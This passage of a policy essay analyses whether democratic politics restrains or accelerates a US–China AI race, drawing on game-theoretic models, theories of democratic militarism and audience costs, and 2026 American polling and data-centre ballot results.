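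Companies then bring up China. Abiri notes that Mark Zuckerberg's prepared talking points for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state AI rules might undermine national security. So the commercial argument explains why one company won't stop alone, but it depends on the argument about China when used against a national limit. Sales abroad are a partial exception, because an American limit would not stop customers in other countries from choosing a Chinese model.

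### Taking the lead before making the bargain

Some people accept that a race is dangerous but think the democracies should win it first and negotiate afterwards. Amodei proposed this in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to scale up AI quickly, secure its supply chain and deny adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer a share of the technology's benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually even its adversaries might prefer the offer to competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the dominance democracies had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

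Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case that June. He thought that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it to get safety right. If it were twelve months ahead, it could spend six months on safety research and still be six months ahead. It could then use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime.

The plan depends on the rival waiting while the lead grows. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that it would have strong reasons not to. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps up and the lead disappears. If they cannot, China may attack the project before it is finished, since a completed system could leave China defenceless. They see three ways to avoid this danger:

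- China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be little reason to race it.
- The United States might hide its progress, but the data centres and power supplies would be hard to conceal.
- China might expect to win, but then the race would be close and America would have no comfortable lead to spend on safety.

A supporter of the plan could point out that the Soviet Union did not attack while only the United States had the atomic bomb, from 1945 to 1949. But the monopoly did not produce a bargain. The Soviet Union rejected the American proposal for international control of atomic energy in 1946 and tested its own bomb in 1949.

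Winning might also destroy the democracy the plan is meant to protect. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence can defeat any foreign army, the few people who control it would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. A hurried, secret project would give the public no say in who those people were. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner expected a victorious government to care about a safety regime, whereas the Trump administration has sought dominance while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

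In 2023 Amodei warned Congress that an American pause would hand power to adversaries, and in 2024 he wanted the coalition of democracies to scale quickly. By September 2026 he wanted to slow down and set common limits before the democracies had secured the superiority he had described in 2024, because the technology itself had become a more urgent danger.

He proposed limiting the slowdown to the size of America's lead, not giving the lead up. This is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of cashing it in. A realist could support that much restraint if someone could measure the lead accurately.

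### Whether racing is the safest choice

Katzke and Futerman accept much of the realist case. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage and that states put their own survival first. But they deny that a state does better by racing when its rival holds back. They argue that the risks of war, loss of control and concentration of power at home would lead each state to prefer joint restraint even to racing alone. They therefore see the race as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

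In their illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing. Holding back is better once *p* exceeds one ninth, so a state needs to be only about 11 per cent confident that its rival will do the same.

In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. It regards both outcomes as equally disastrous. Katzke and Futerman concede that a realist government would race in this case, since it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. The required confidence rises from 11 to 90 per cent because, relative to being left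 behind, racing is much less dangerous in this example.

They expect verification to provide the necessary trust. Projects on this scale currently need huge data centres that rivals can observe, so inspectors would not have to examine every civilian use of AI. But they acknowledge that inspection would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms will probably eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

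Katzke and Futerman also give realists an argument against relying on public promises. They doubt that any realistic commitment could change a state's payoffs when its survival is at stake. A leader who fears national defeat will not worry much about embarrassment at the polls. A public commitment is therefore less likely to reassure China, unless inspectors can check that America is keeping it. An offensive realist would reject the payoffs Katzke and Futerman assume, because offensive realism holds that a state wants a decisive lead even over a rival that has stopped racing.

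In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) challenge the premise that racing always serves a state's interests. Their model gives a safe victory a value of 1 and uses *C* for the harm from losing control of superintelligence. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing that loss of control, while a state that pauses avoids causing it but loses speed.

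Take two equally capable states in a contest where the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about the technology. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning safely, worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to about 82 per cent, and its expected payoff is

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

This falls below 0.5 when *C* exceeds about 1.6. But if the other state is racing, a state that pauses has only an 18 per cent chance of winning, and pausing is better only when *C* exceeds about 8.9.

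| Cost of losing control (*C*) | What self-interest recommends |
|---|---|
| **Below 1.6** | Race, whatever the rival does |
| **Between 1.6 and 8.9** | Pause if the rival pauses, race if it races |
| **Above 8.9** | Pause, whatever the rival does |

A moratorium can therefore benefit both states even if neither is altruistic. Realists can still point to two of the four situations that Roussel and colleagues describe. In "Preemption", the cost of catastrophe seems low enough for both states to race. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the weaker state tries to overtake it. For example, if the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both behave alike, and *C* is 3, the leader does best to pause but the weaker state does best to race. This cuts the leader's chance of winning to about 62 per cent.

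The model also treats each country as a single person making one choice, and assumes that both expect the same harm from a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues recognise that real leaders face elections and may disagree about the danger. They think the perceived harm is rising, and cite opinion polls, experts' warnings and new government safety institutes. Public concern could move a country from the first row of the table to the second, but only if it changes what its leaders believe or stand to lose. Roussel and colleagues also count President Biden's 2023 order requiring AI developers to share safety test results with the government as a sign of progress. Trump rescinded the order when he took office in 2025, calling its requirements a threat to American technological leadership.

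## The view that participation can drive races harder

Kant expected citizens to be cautious about war because they would have to fight in it and pay for it. Many voters in rich democracies now do little of either, so they may want more military power than their country needs. Democratic politics can also make a race harder to leave. Leaders who take a public stand may lose votes if they back down, and opposition parties, contractors and newspapers can gain by warning that the country has fallen behind.

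### Security at a discount

The political scientist Jonathan Caverley argues in *Democratic Militarism* (2014) that the average voter, meaning the voter with the median income, finds force more attractive when few lives are lost and a rich minority pays most of the bill. Half the electorate earns more than this voter and half earns less, so if people's views on spending follow their incomes, whichever side this voter joins has a majority.

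Suppose a weapons programme costs 100 per head on average and is worth 80 to each person in added security. The country loses 20 per head. A proportional tax takes the same percentage of every income, so someone on the mean income pays 100. But a few very large incomes pull the mean well above the median. If the median voter earns 60 per cent of the mean, she pays 60 for security worth 80 to her.

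| Income, as a share of the mean | Tax | Value of the programme | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 40 | 80 | +40 |
| **60% (median voter)** | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| **100%** | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| **300%** | 300 | 80 | −220 |

Everyone who earns less than 80 per cent of the mean gains, and they are a majority, so the median voter is now biased in the same direction as the leader in the example based on Jackson and Morelli's model. *Democratic Militarism* likewise concludes that voters can have the incentives Kant attributed to despots.

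Replacing soldiers with autonomous systems makes the discount larger. Suppose the programme relies on conscripts, and only 40 of the 100 is money. The other 60 is lost time and the risk of injury or death, which fall equally on rich and poor families. The median voter bears 24 in tax and 60 in service, a total of 84, and votes no. If machines replace the conscripts and the whole 100 becomes money, she pays 60 and votes yes. She would still vote yes if the machines raised the cost to 130, because her share would be 78, although the country would lose 50 per head instead of 20. Her burden falls because richer taxpayers can pay part of her share of a drone, whereas under universal conscription they cannot serve in her son's place. The change would be smaller in a country with a volunteer army, where most families already avoid the risks of service.

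France's war in Algeria followed this pattern. Caverley reports that between the end of 1955 and 1957 French troop numbers rose by a factor of two and a half, while spending on the war rose nearly eightfold. Exemptions spared much of the middle class from service. In September 1957, 51 per cent of French respondents called the war the country's most important problem, but only 9 per cent called it the most important problem for themselves and their families.

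In his reply to critics in Lake, Coyne and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12* (2016), Caverley also reported that people with lower incomes were more likely to support higher military spending in polls from 37 democracies. This gap in support between rich and poor was generally wider in more unequal countries, although The Monkey Cage's *Income Inequality and Democratic Militarism* (2013) noted that the United States in 2006 was a clear exception. Caverley's historical cases include Victorian Britain, which greatly widened the right to vote before its empire expanded late in the century. The order of events fits his theory but doesn't show that the new voters caused the expansion, and he conceded that he had not tried to explain his cases completely.

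His statistical evidence is also stronger on how democracies arm and use force than on how much they spend. Under threat, they put a larger share of their defence budgets into equipment, and those with heavily equipped forces were more likely to use them to change the status quo. But *Democratic Militarism* leaves open whether democracies spend more on defence overall, because military budgets drift over time in ways that make the comparison unreliable.

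The theory depends heavily on who really pays. David Lake, who introduced the roundtable, pointed out that taxes on consumption and wages offset much of the progressivity of income tax, and that rich people can influence policy in ways other than voting. In the example, if half the money came from a flat charge per head and half from the proportional tax, the median voter would pay 50 plus 30, or 80, which is exactly what the programme is worth to her. A slightly larger flat charge would make her vote no.

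Newer surveys give the theory less support. Boyer, Foucault and Garson (2026), in *French Citizens' Support for Financing Defense Spending*, asked a representative sample whether they would accept lower defence spending in return for lower taxes. Income had no consistent effect on the answers. *Paying for Defence in High-Threat Environments* (2025), a study of Germany, Italy and Japan, found no link between people's economic status and how they wanted to fund defence. It attributes this to people thinking about what is good for the country when they answer such questions. Among the French respondents who favoured higher taxes for defence, 49 per cent chose a wealth tax and 18 per cent chose VAT. But a general wish for the rich to pay isn't enough to support Caverley's argument, which also requires poorer voters to want more arms because they pay less of the cost.

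Even if Caverley is right, giving voters less power might not help. Lake expects autocracies to be more aggressive still, because a dictator can tax or conscript the poor and keep the gains for a small group of supporters. Caverley replied that modern war is expensive and the poor have little money to take.

### Leaders who cannot back down

Audience costs, the penalties voters impose on leaders who go back on a public commitment, can also prolong a confrontation. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, escalate or back down, and audience costs grow as the crisis goes on.

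Suppose a leader expects to lose 6 units from war but, at first, only 2 from giving way. Each week of public threats adds 1 unit to the loss from giving way, so after five weeks she prefers war, even though neither the dispute nor the armies have changed. If her opponent also prefers war by then, neither will give way. In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is always less likely to back down.

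Fearon was writing about crises, and an arms race seldom has a single moment when a leader backs down. But a president who has promised voters to stay ahead of China faces a similar choice whenever someone proposes a limit. Public commitments can therefore make restraint harder as well as easier.

It is hard to tell from history whether voters punish leaders who back down, because leaders who expect punishment avoid making threats they may have to abandon. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments to test this. Respondents read about a president who either stayed out of a crisis or threatened force and then backed down. They disapproved more of the president who backed down, and their disapproval grew with the level of escalation.

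Critics doubt that this penalty matters much outside surveys. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) objected that respondents dislike inconsistent politicians in general, so the experiments may reveal little about foreign policy. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any sign of them. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to back out of. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched an earlier speech, and no dovish public punished a leader for dropping a threat. The few examples of audience costs came from countries where the public was already hawkish, so a leader who backed down would have been unpopular anyway. On this evidence, openness makes backing down harder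 mainly for leaders whose voters already want confrontation.

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) estimated each country's audience costs by fitting a model of repeated disputes to monthly records from 1993 to 2007, then calculated what would happen if those costs rose. In 81 per cent of cases, counting each pair of countries once from each side, a country with higher costs would start more disputes, because it could expect its opponent to give way. But opponents would become more reluctant to start disputes with it. If both countries' costs rose, lasting peace would become more likely in 80 per cent of pairs.

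They also found that a free press raises audience costs, while having a long-standing rival lowers them. Voters seem to give leaders some leeway in disputes with old enemies. This is encouraging for restraint, because most races are between long-standing rivals.

Voters may punish broken promises of restraint as well. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) gave more than 2,200 people a story in which one country invaded another. In some versions the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing, and in others he promised to stay out and then sent troops. He lost support in both cases, but lost more for dropping the threat. If races work the same way, leaders will find it harder to break a public promise to win than a public promise to hold back.

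When the president cited new information as his reason for dropping the threat, respondents rewarded him for changing course. A leader who had promised to win an AI race might therefore be able to slow down after a serious accident without losing public approval. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) give another reason for hope in *Decomposing Audience Costs*. They find that people also punish leaders for threatening force in the first place, so part of the disapproval in such experiments reflects a dislike of belligerence.

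Punishing leaders who back down can even promote peace. In *The accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost*, Ashworth and Ramsay (2022) modeled how voters should treat a leader who is more willing to fight than they are. Voters should always treat her worse for starting a crisis and then backing down than for staying out of it, because this discourages reckless challenges. Once a crisis has begun, the best policy depends on the cost of war. If the cost is low, voters should reward settling over fighting, to offset the leader's eagerness. If it is very high, they should punish settling, which strengthens her bargaining position and always leads to peace in the model. But the model assumes that all citizens bear the same cost. Caverley's median voter, who pays a reduced share of the cost of war, might not want to restrain an eager leader at all.

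### Who gains from alarm

Competition for votes can push a leader to take a hard line. An opposition party may claim that the government has let a rival get ahead. The government may know that this is false but be unable to prove it without revealing its intelligence sources. It can protect itself politically by building more weapons, and the opposition can then demand still more. This is called outbidding, and critics of democracy's record in arms races often cite Britain's naval scare of 1909 and the American "missile gap" of the late 1950s as examples.

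Outbidding works because false reassurance is usually easier to punish than false alarm. Suppose a politician loses 10 points of support if she denies a gap that turns out to be real, but only 1 point if she warns of a gap that doesn't exist, since the truth may not emerge for years. If *p* is the chance that the gap is real, she expects to lose 10*p* points by denying it and 1 − *p* by warning of it. Warning is safer whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If she also lost 10 points for a false alarm, warning would be safer only when a gap was more likely than not. Early, reliable information about the rival would therefore weaken the incentive to exaggerate.

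Contractors and experts have their own reasons to warn of threats. In the roundtable on Caverley's book, the economist Christopher Coyne cited an account of the "terrorism industry" that grew up after the attacks of September 2001. The industry's officials, consultants and specialists could expand their work by overstating the danger, and secrecy made their claims hard to check.

Snyder expected opposition politicians to gain by exposing a bad argument for arming, but they can also gain by making one.

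Outbidding also complicates Caverley's evidence. Elizabeth Saunders, another member of the roundtable, noted that most voters pay little attention to foreign policy and take many of their opinions from political leaders. A poll in which poorer people favour military spending may therefore reflect what politicians have told them. Caverley accepts that voters seldom start conflicts, but he thinks leaders still need their consent, which is easier to get when arming costs voters little.

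Advocates of participation can answer that outbidding is a fault of elections and secrecy. Members of a citizens' assembly have no seats to defend, so they gain nothing by sounding tougher than one another, and they can question experts from both sides. This answers the worry about exaggeration well, but it is a weaker answer to Caverley, whose voter isn't mistaken, because she knows what the programme is worth to her and what she will pay. He writes that "no marketplace of ideas will cure it". An assembly might persuade her to consider the people who pay more than she does, but better information about the rival would not change her calculation.

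### When each prediction should hold

The two camps are often describing publics in different circumstances.

| | Restraint is more likely when | Harder racing is more likely when |
|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | Most voters bear a visible share of the cost | A rich minority, investors or later taxpayers bear it |
| **Who informs the public** | Independent sources can check claims about the rival | People who gain from alarm control the evidence |
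| **How near the threat seems** | The danger is distant or disputed | People expect an attack or a decisive defeat |

European rearmament gives some evidence about how people want to pay for defence. Sacchi, Buzzelli and de la Porte (2025), in *'Guns versus butter' in public opinion*, surveyed 22,370 people in ten democracies and found widespread opposition to cutting welfare to pay for the military. In France, which was not among the ten, Boyer and colleagues found that 62 per cent wanted to fund a larger defence budget by cutting other state spending, while 14 per cent chose higher taxes. People seem to accept cuts in general more easily than cuts to pensions or schools. A government that says what people must give up should therefore face more resistance than one that stays vague. The new Dutch government has done so by asking citizens and businesses for a "freedom contribution" towards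 defence (RUSI, *Who Will Pay the Cost of Freedom in Europe?*).

In 2026 polls, most Americans wanted the AI race to slow down, even though private investors have paid for much of it. Under the cheap-force argument, that funding should have made voters keen on it. They may expect the race to hurt them in other ways, such as through higher electricity bills or lost jobs, or they may fear the technology more than they fear China.

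A nearby threat can lead people to support defence spending despite concern about its cost. In the French survey, people who thought the risk of armed conflict in the European Union was fairly high were 23 percentage points more likely to refuse a cut in defence spending than those who thought it very low. Those who thought the risk very high were only 13 points more likely to refuse. Boyer and colleagues suggest that some of this last group may fear that more arms would provoke a war, or doubt that the state could cope with one.

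Estonia and Latvia are rearming quickly even though ordinary people bear much of the cost. Jacobin's *In the Baltics, Rearmament Clashes With Regressive Taxes* (2026) reports that both governments have relied on regressive taxes and spending cuts while defence budgets rise towards 5 per cent of national income. Neither country could hope to dominate Russia, so they are arming for security. Their build-up still shows that a government can arm rapidly without shielding most voters from the cost.

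In the earlier example, suppose fear of attack raises the programme's value from 80 to 110 per person. A voter who pays the full 100 then has good reason to support it, whatever the tax system. But that value holds only if the rival does nothing in return. If the rival builds a matching programme, both countries may spend 100 per person and be no safer.

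## Whether publics want restraint

Kant expected people to be cautious about a race when they pay for it themselves, and Caverley expected them to want more weapons when somebody else pays. American opinion on AI gives both views some support. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and most also think it matters that their country leads the world in it.

### How fast AI should go

Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026. All five found majorities for a slower pace, but the size of those majorities differed by up to 22 points. Question wording explains much of the difference.

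| Pollster | Date and sample | What respondents were judging | Too fast, slow down or stop | About right | Too slow or speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CBS News/YouGov** | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | What companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| **Fox News** | 23–26 January, 1,005 registered voters | The pace at which the use of AI is moving | 59% | 33% | 6% |
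| **AP-NORC** | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | The pace at which AI technology is developing in the United States | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| **Economist/YouGov** | 2–5 October, 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% | 21% | 1% |
| **Quinnipiac** | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety, keep going or move faster | 77% | 14% | 5% |

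CBS and Quinnipiac both asked what companies should do, about a week apart. Quinnipiac offered a slowdown "until their safety can be evaluated", and few people object to a safety check. CBS attached no such condition, so its 55 per cent is probably the better guide to how many Americans want a slower pace for its own sake. The other three pollsters asked only for an opinion about speed, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still not want the government to act.

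However, no more than 8 per cent of respondents in any of the five polls wanted AI to advance faster. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 2 per cent thought it was advancing too slowly in February.

Democrats and Republicans moved apart during the year. YouGov (2026) reported that, in late May and early June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By early October the figures were 82 and 59 per cent. YouGov interviewed all adults the first time and only registered voters the second, which may account for some of the change. But Trump had rejected a slowdown in between and Democratic candidates had attacked him for it, so some voters were probably following their party. Most Republicans still thought AI was advancing too quickly, but only 41 per cent of Republicans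 told CBS in September that companies should slow down or stop, so those who were concerned about the pace did not necessarily disagree with Trump.

Groups that campaign on AI also report strong support for caution. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that nearly three-quarters of American adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds wanted an immediate pause until developers had proved their systems safe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey in which voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. A voter could support such standards to make AI safer without wanting anyone to slow down.

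### How much the lead matters

In spring 2025, RAND, an American policy institute, asked 2,000 people to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. Some 72 per cent rated it 6 or higher, and 37 per cent gave it a 10 (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). The results were almost identical when RAND asked how worrying Chinese leadership would be. RAND concluded that the public broadly shared the White House's view of AI as a race the country must win.

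Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. In it, 43 per cent called American leadership extremely or very important, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too or not at all important. The 43 per cent is lower than RAND's 72 per cent, but the surveys used different scales, so the gap doesn't show that enthusiasm fell. Counting "somewhat important" brings Pew's total to 77 per cent. Among adults under 30, 26 per cent thought leadership extremely or very important, compared with 56 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

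Neither RAND nor Pew asked what people would give up for the lead. Fox News came closer in December 2025 by asking 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reported that about eight in ten chose careful development. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reported that in that year's Axios Harris poll, which did not mention China, 77 per cent wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower. Mentioning China seems to have changed few minds, although Fox did not tell voters that careful development might mean losing the lead.

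The polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026 to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping America's lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most preferred stricter rules even if these might let China take the lead. Even on those terms, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. In a March 2025 survey by the same firm, majorities had also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development. Swartz concluded that voters want both safety and the lead, but that most choose safety when they can't have both.

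This is the most direct evidence that Americans would make sacrifices for restraint, but Swartz's text does not give the question's exact wording, the percentages or the margin of error. The percentages matter because a majority of 70 per cent would be much stronger evidence than one of 51 per cent.

The word "might" also matters, because it allows a voter to choose safety in the poll even if she values the lead more. Suppose she values stricter rules at 3 and the lead at 10, and thinks there is a probability *p* that the rules would make America lose the lead. She prefers the rules as long as 3 > 10*p*, or *p* is below 30 per cent. If events convinced her that China was about to overtake America, she would turn against the rules even though her values had stayed the same.

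In an older poll reported by America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group, more Americans saw Chinese leadership in AI as the greater risk to their safety than saw rapid American development as the greater risk. Mentioning the Chinese threat reduced support for restrictions, but even then only a minority chose rapid development.

None of these pollsters asked voters both whether they would slow down if China did and whether they would slow down if China did not. The two answers together would show whether voters see the race as a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Change Research's question is close to the second question. But voters who accept stricter rules may expect, as Abiri does, that the rules would slow development only a little, in which case they have not agreed to let China win.

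### What information changes

Giving the public more information might weaken its restraint if better-informed people are keener on racing. RAND's survey offers slight evidence that they are. People who rated themselves as more familiar with AI also rated American leadership as more important, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age. They were no more worried than others about Chinese leadership. RAND inferred that they wanted the opportunities the technology offers.

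But people who like AI are also more likely to seek it out, so familiarity may not have caused their opinion. Among Americans as a whole, use of AI rose over the following year while opinions of it soured, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026).

Many Americans are also wrong or unsure about who is ahead. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, 18 per cent saw the two as equal, and 33 per cent were not sure. In the chatbot ranking Abiri cited, the best American model still led the best Chinese one in early 2025, though by only 1.7 per cent, and both Trump and Amodei assumed an American lead in September 2026. Respondents may have been thinking of robots, factories or surveillance, which a chatbot ranking does not measure.

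A public that wrongly believes it is behind can push its government to catch up, as Americans did over the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s. Pew's figures show little sign of this in AI. Women were more likely than men to think China was ahead (41 per cent to 31), but less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (36 per cent to 50). Democrats differed from Republicans in the same way. These are averages for large groups, and individuals who think China is ahead may still be the most eager to race. People who learned that America was ahead might feel it was safe to slow down, or they might become more attached to a lead they hadn't known about.

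Experiments are a better test than comparing groups, because researchers randomly assign what each person is told. In a study reported in 2019, researchers in Oxford's Governance of AI Program told Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning, then gave some of them a short news article. One version quoted a National Security Council official on the need to invest heavily and stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and a third quoted Stephen Hawking on that risk and on using AI for the good of all humanity.

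GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the call to stay ahead changed little. Musk's warning cut agreement with more military investment in AI by 27 per cent, while Hawking's had no clear effect. I would not put much weight on Musk's result, because it is odd that two warnings about the same war had such different effects. Even respondents who saw no article read that a race was beginning, so the experiment tested arguments about how to respond to a race but cannot show how the idea of a race affects opinion.

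On average, respondents weakly agreed both with investing more to avoid falling behind China and with cooperating even if it meant giving up some American advantages. Their answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Many people evidently did not see that an arms build-up might make cooperation harder. Those who read Musk's warning were more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives, which suggests that explaining the trade-off can matter more than telling people which policy to support.

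A deliberative poll would give people more time to think about the question. Organisers survey a random sample, let its members question experts and discuss the subject in small groups, and then survey them again. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University held one on how AI chatbots should behave, with participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Nobody seems to have held one on whether to race, so the hope that deliberation would make a public more cautious remains largely untested.

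### Approval of the bomb

People who favour caution in peacetime may abandon it in a war. In a survey experiment reported in *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. Respondents became much more willing to use them when nuclear weapons had an advantage over conventional ones in destroying an important target. Those who objected mostly feared setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

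In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) recreated the choice President Truman faced in 1945. In July 2015 a representative sample of Americans read a news story in which Iran attacked a US warship and Congress declared war. The president could order a march on Tehran that might kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to try to end the war. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that 60 per cent approved of a strike that would kill 2 million civilians. According to Sagan in The Harvard Crimson (2017), approval was about the same when the strike would kill 100,000.

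In ordinary polls, the share of Americans who approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell from 85 per cent in August 1945 to 46 per cent in 2015. Sagan and Valentino suspected that such polls were misleading because respondents did not have to choose between saving foreign civilians and saving American soldiers. Most polls on the pace of AI have the same weakness, since respondents give their views on its speed without having to say what they would sacrifice to slow it down.

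Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was "unlikely to be a serious constraint on any president" considering nuclear use in a war. Largely as Caverley would predict, their respondents approved of force that spared their own soldiers. This attitude is not unique to Americans. In Schwartz's (2024) experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents supported a nuclear attack, and support was no lower when an ally or partner carried it out than when their own country did.

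These results are less damaging to the case for restraint in an AI race than they first appear. None of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to fear nuclear retaliation, whereas China could retaliate against the United States. Approving the use of a weapon during a war is also different from wanting to build more weapons in peacetime. And if people object to using nuclear weapons mainly because other countries might then use them too, they may object to an AI build-up once they expect the rival to match it. However, the experiments suggest that a cautious public could quickly come to support racing if a crisis made it look like the way to save American lives.

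### Opinion outside the United States

Much less is known about whether people elsewhere want their countries to race. Surveys suggest that people in China are enthusiastic about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans and 36 per cent of people in the Netherlands. The Chinese respondents were more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and people may hesitate to tell a pollster that they disagree with their government. Liking AI products is also not the same as wanting supremacy over America. Still, American voters have little reason, on these figures, to expect that public alarm in China would slow the country's AI programme.

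Europeans' views on paying for defence are clearer than their views on the pace of AI. The Dutch figure suggests that some Europeans share Americans' wariness, but it is not evidence of what they would do if their own companies were close to a decisive lead. It is therefore risky to treat American opinion in 2026 as public opinion in general.

### From opinions to votes

In November 2026, a few dozen American communities voted directly on one part of the AI build-up, the construction of data centres. The side that wanted to limit them won 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by the election website Ballotpedia. Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 that would have supported construction. Ohio had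 21 of the 41 measures, and several towns there banned centres using more than 25 megawatts, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory.

Such measures tend to reach the ballot where people already object to a project, so these communities are not representative of the country. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities nationally, including most Republicans, opposed a data centre in their own community.

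The votes are weaker evidence of what people think about the race with China, because their complaints were about electricity bills, water, noise and land. In September, Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, reported that 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. One Virginia Republican they interviewed thought data centres helped keep the country competitive but worried about how much electricity they used. Someone with his views could vote against a nearby data centre and still want America to win the race.

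Other voters had wider worries. At a panel reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan described focus groups that called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would bring more surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control.

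It is much less clear that AI decided who won office. In Buchanan's post-election polling, only 1 per cent named AI as the issue that drove their vote, the lowest share for any issue offered. CBS reported that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Both findings can be true, because a voter may weigh several major factors but name only one as decisive. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters polled by the AP named the economy as the country's most important issue, and three in ten named the state of democracy.

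If four-fifths of the 1 per cent who put AI first chose Democrats because of it and the rest chose Republicans, the issue widened the Democratic margin by 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6 of a percentage point, which could decide only a very close race. AI's total effect may have been larger, since some of the voters who put the cost of living first were presumably thinking of their electricity bills.

Some journalists credited AI with a larger role. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that opposition to data centres helped shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reported that Democrats who had taken hard lines on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South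 Carolina*, most Republicans backed by the AI industry's super PACs, political groups that can spend without limit, lost their races. But Republicans did badly overall that year. CBS's exit polls linked their losses to discontent with the economy, and most Republican voters who opposed data centres still voted for their party.

Politicians may respond to an opinion before they lose an election over it. Mamo pointed out that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the vote approached. He took this as a sign of public resistance, though he had not seen the governors' private polling. The Republican lost and the Democrat won.

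Voters who want restraint also have trouble knowing whom to vote for. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early 2026, 57 per cent thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, but voters trusted neither party to deal with it, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Fox's respondents were divided over who should oversee the technology: 28 per cent chose the tech industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president.

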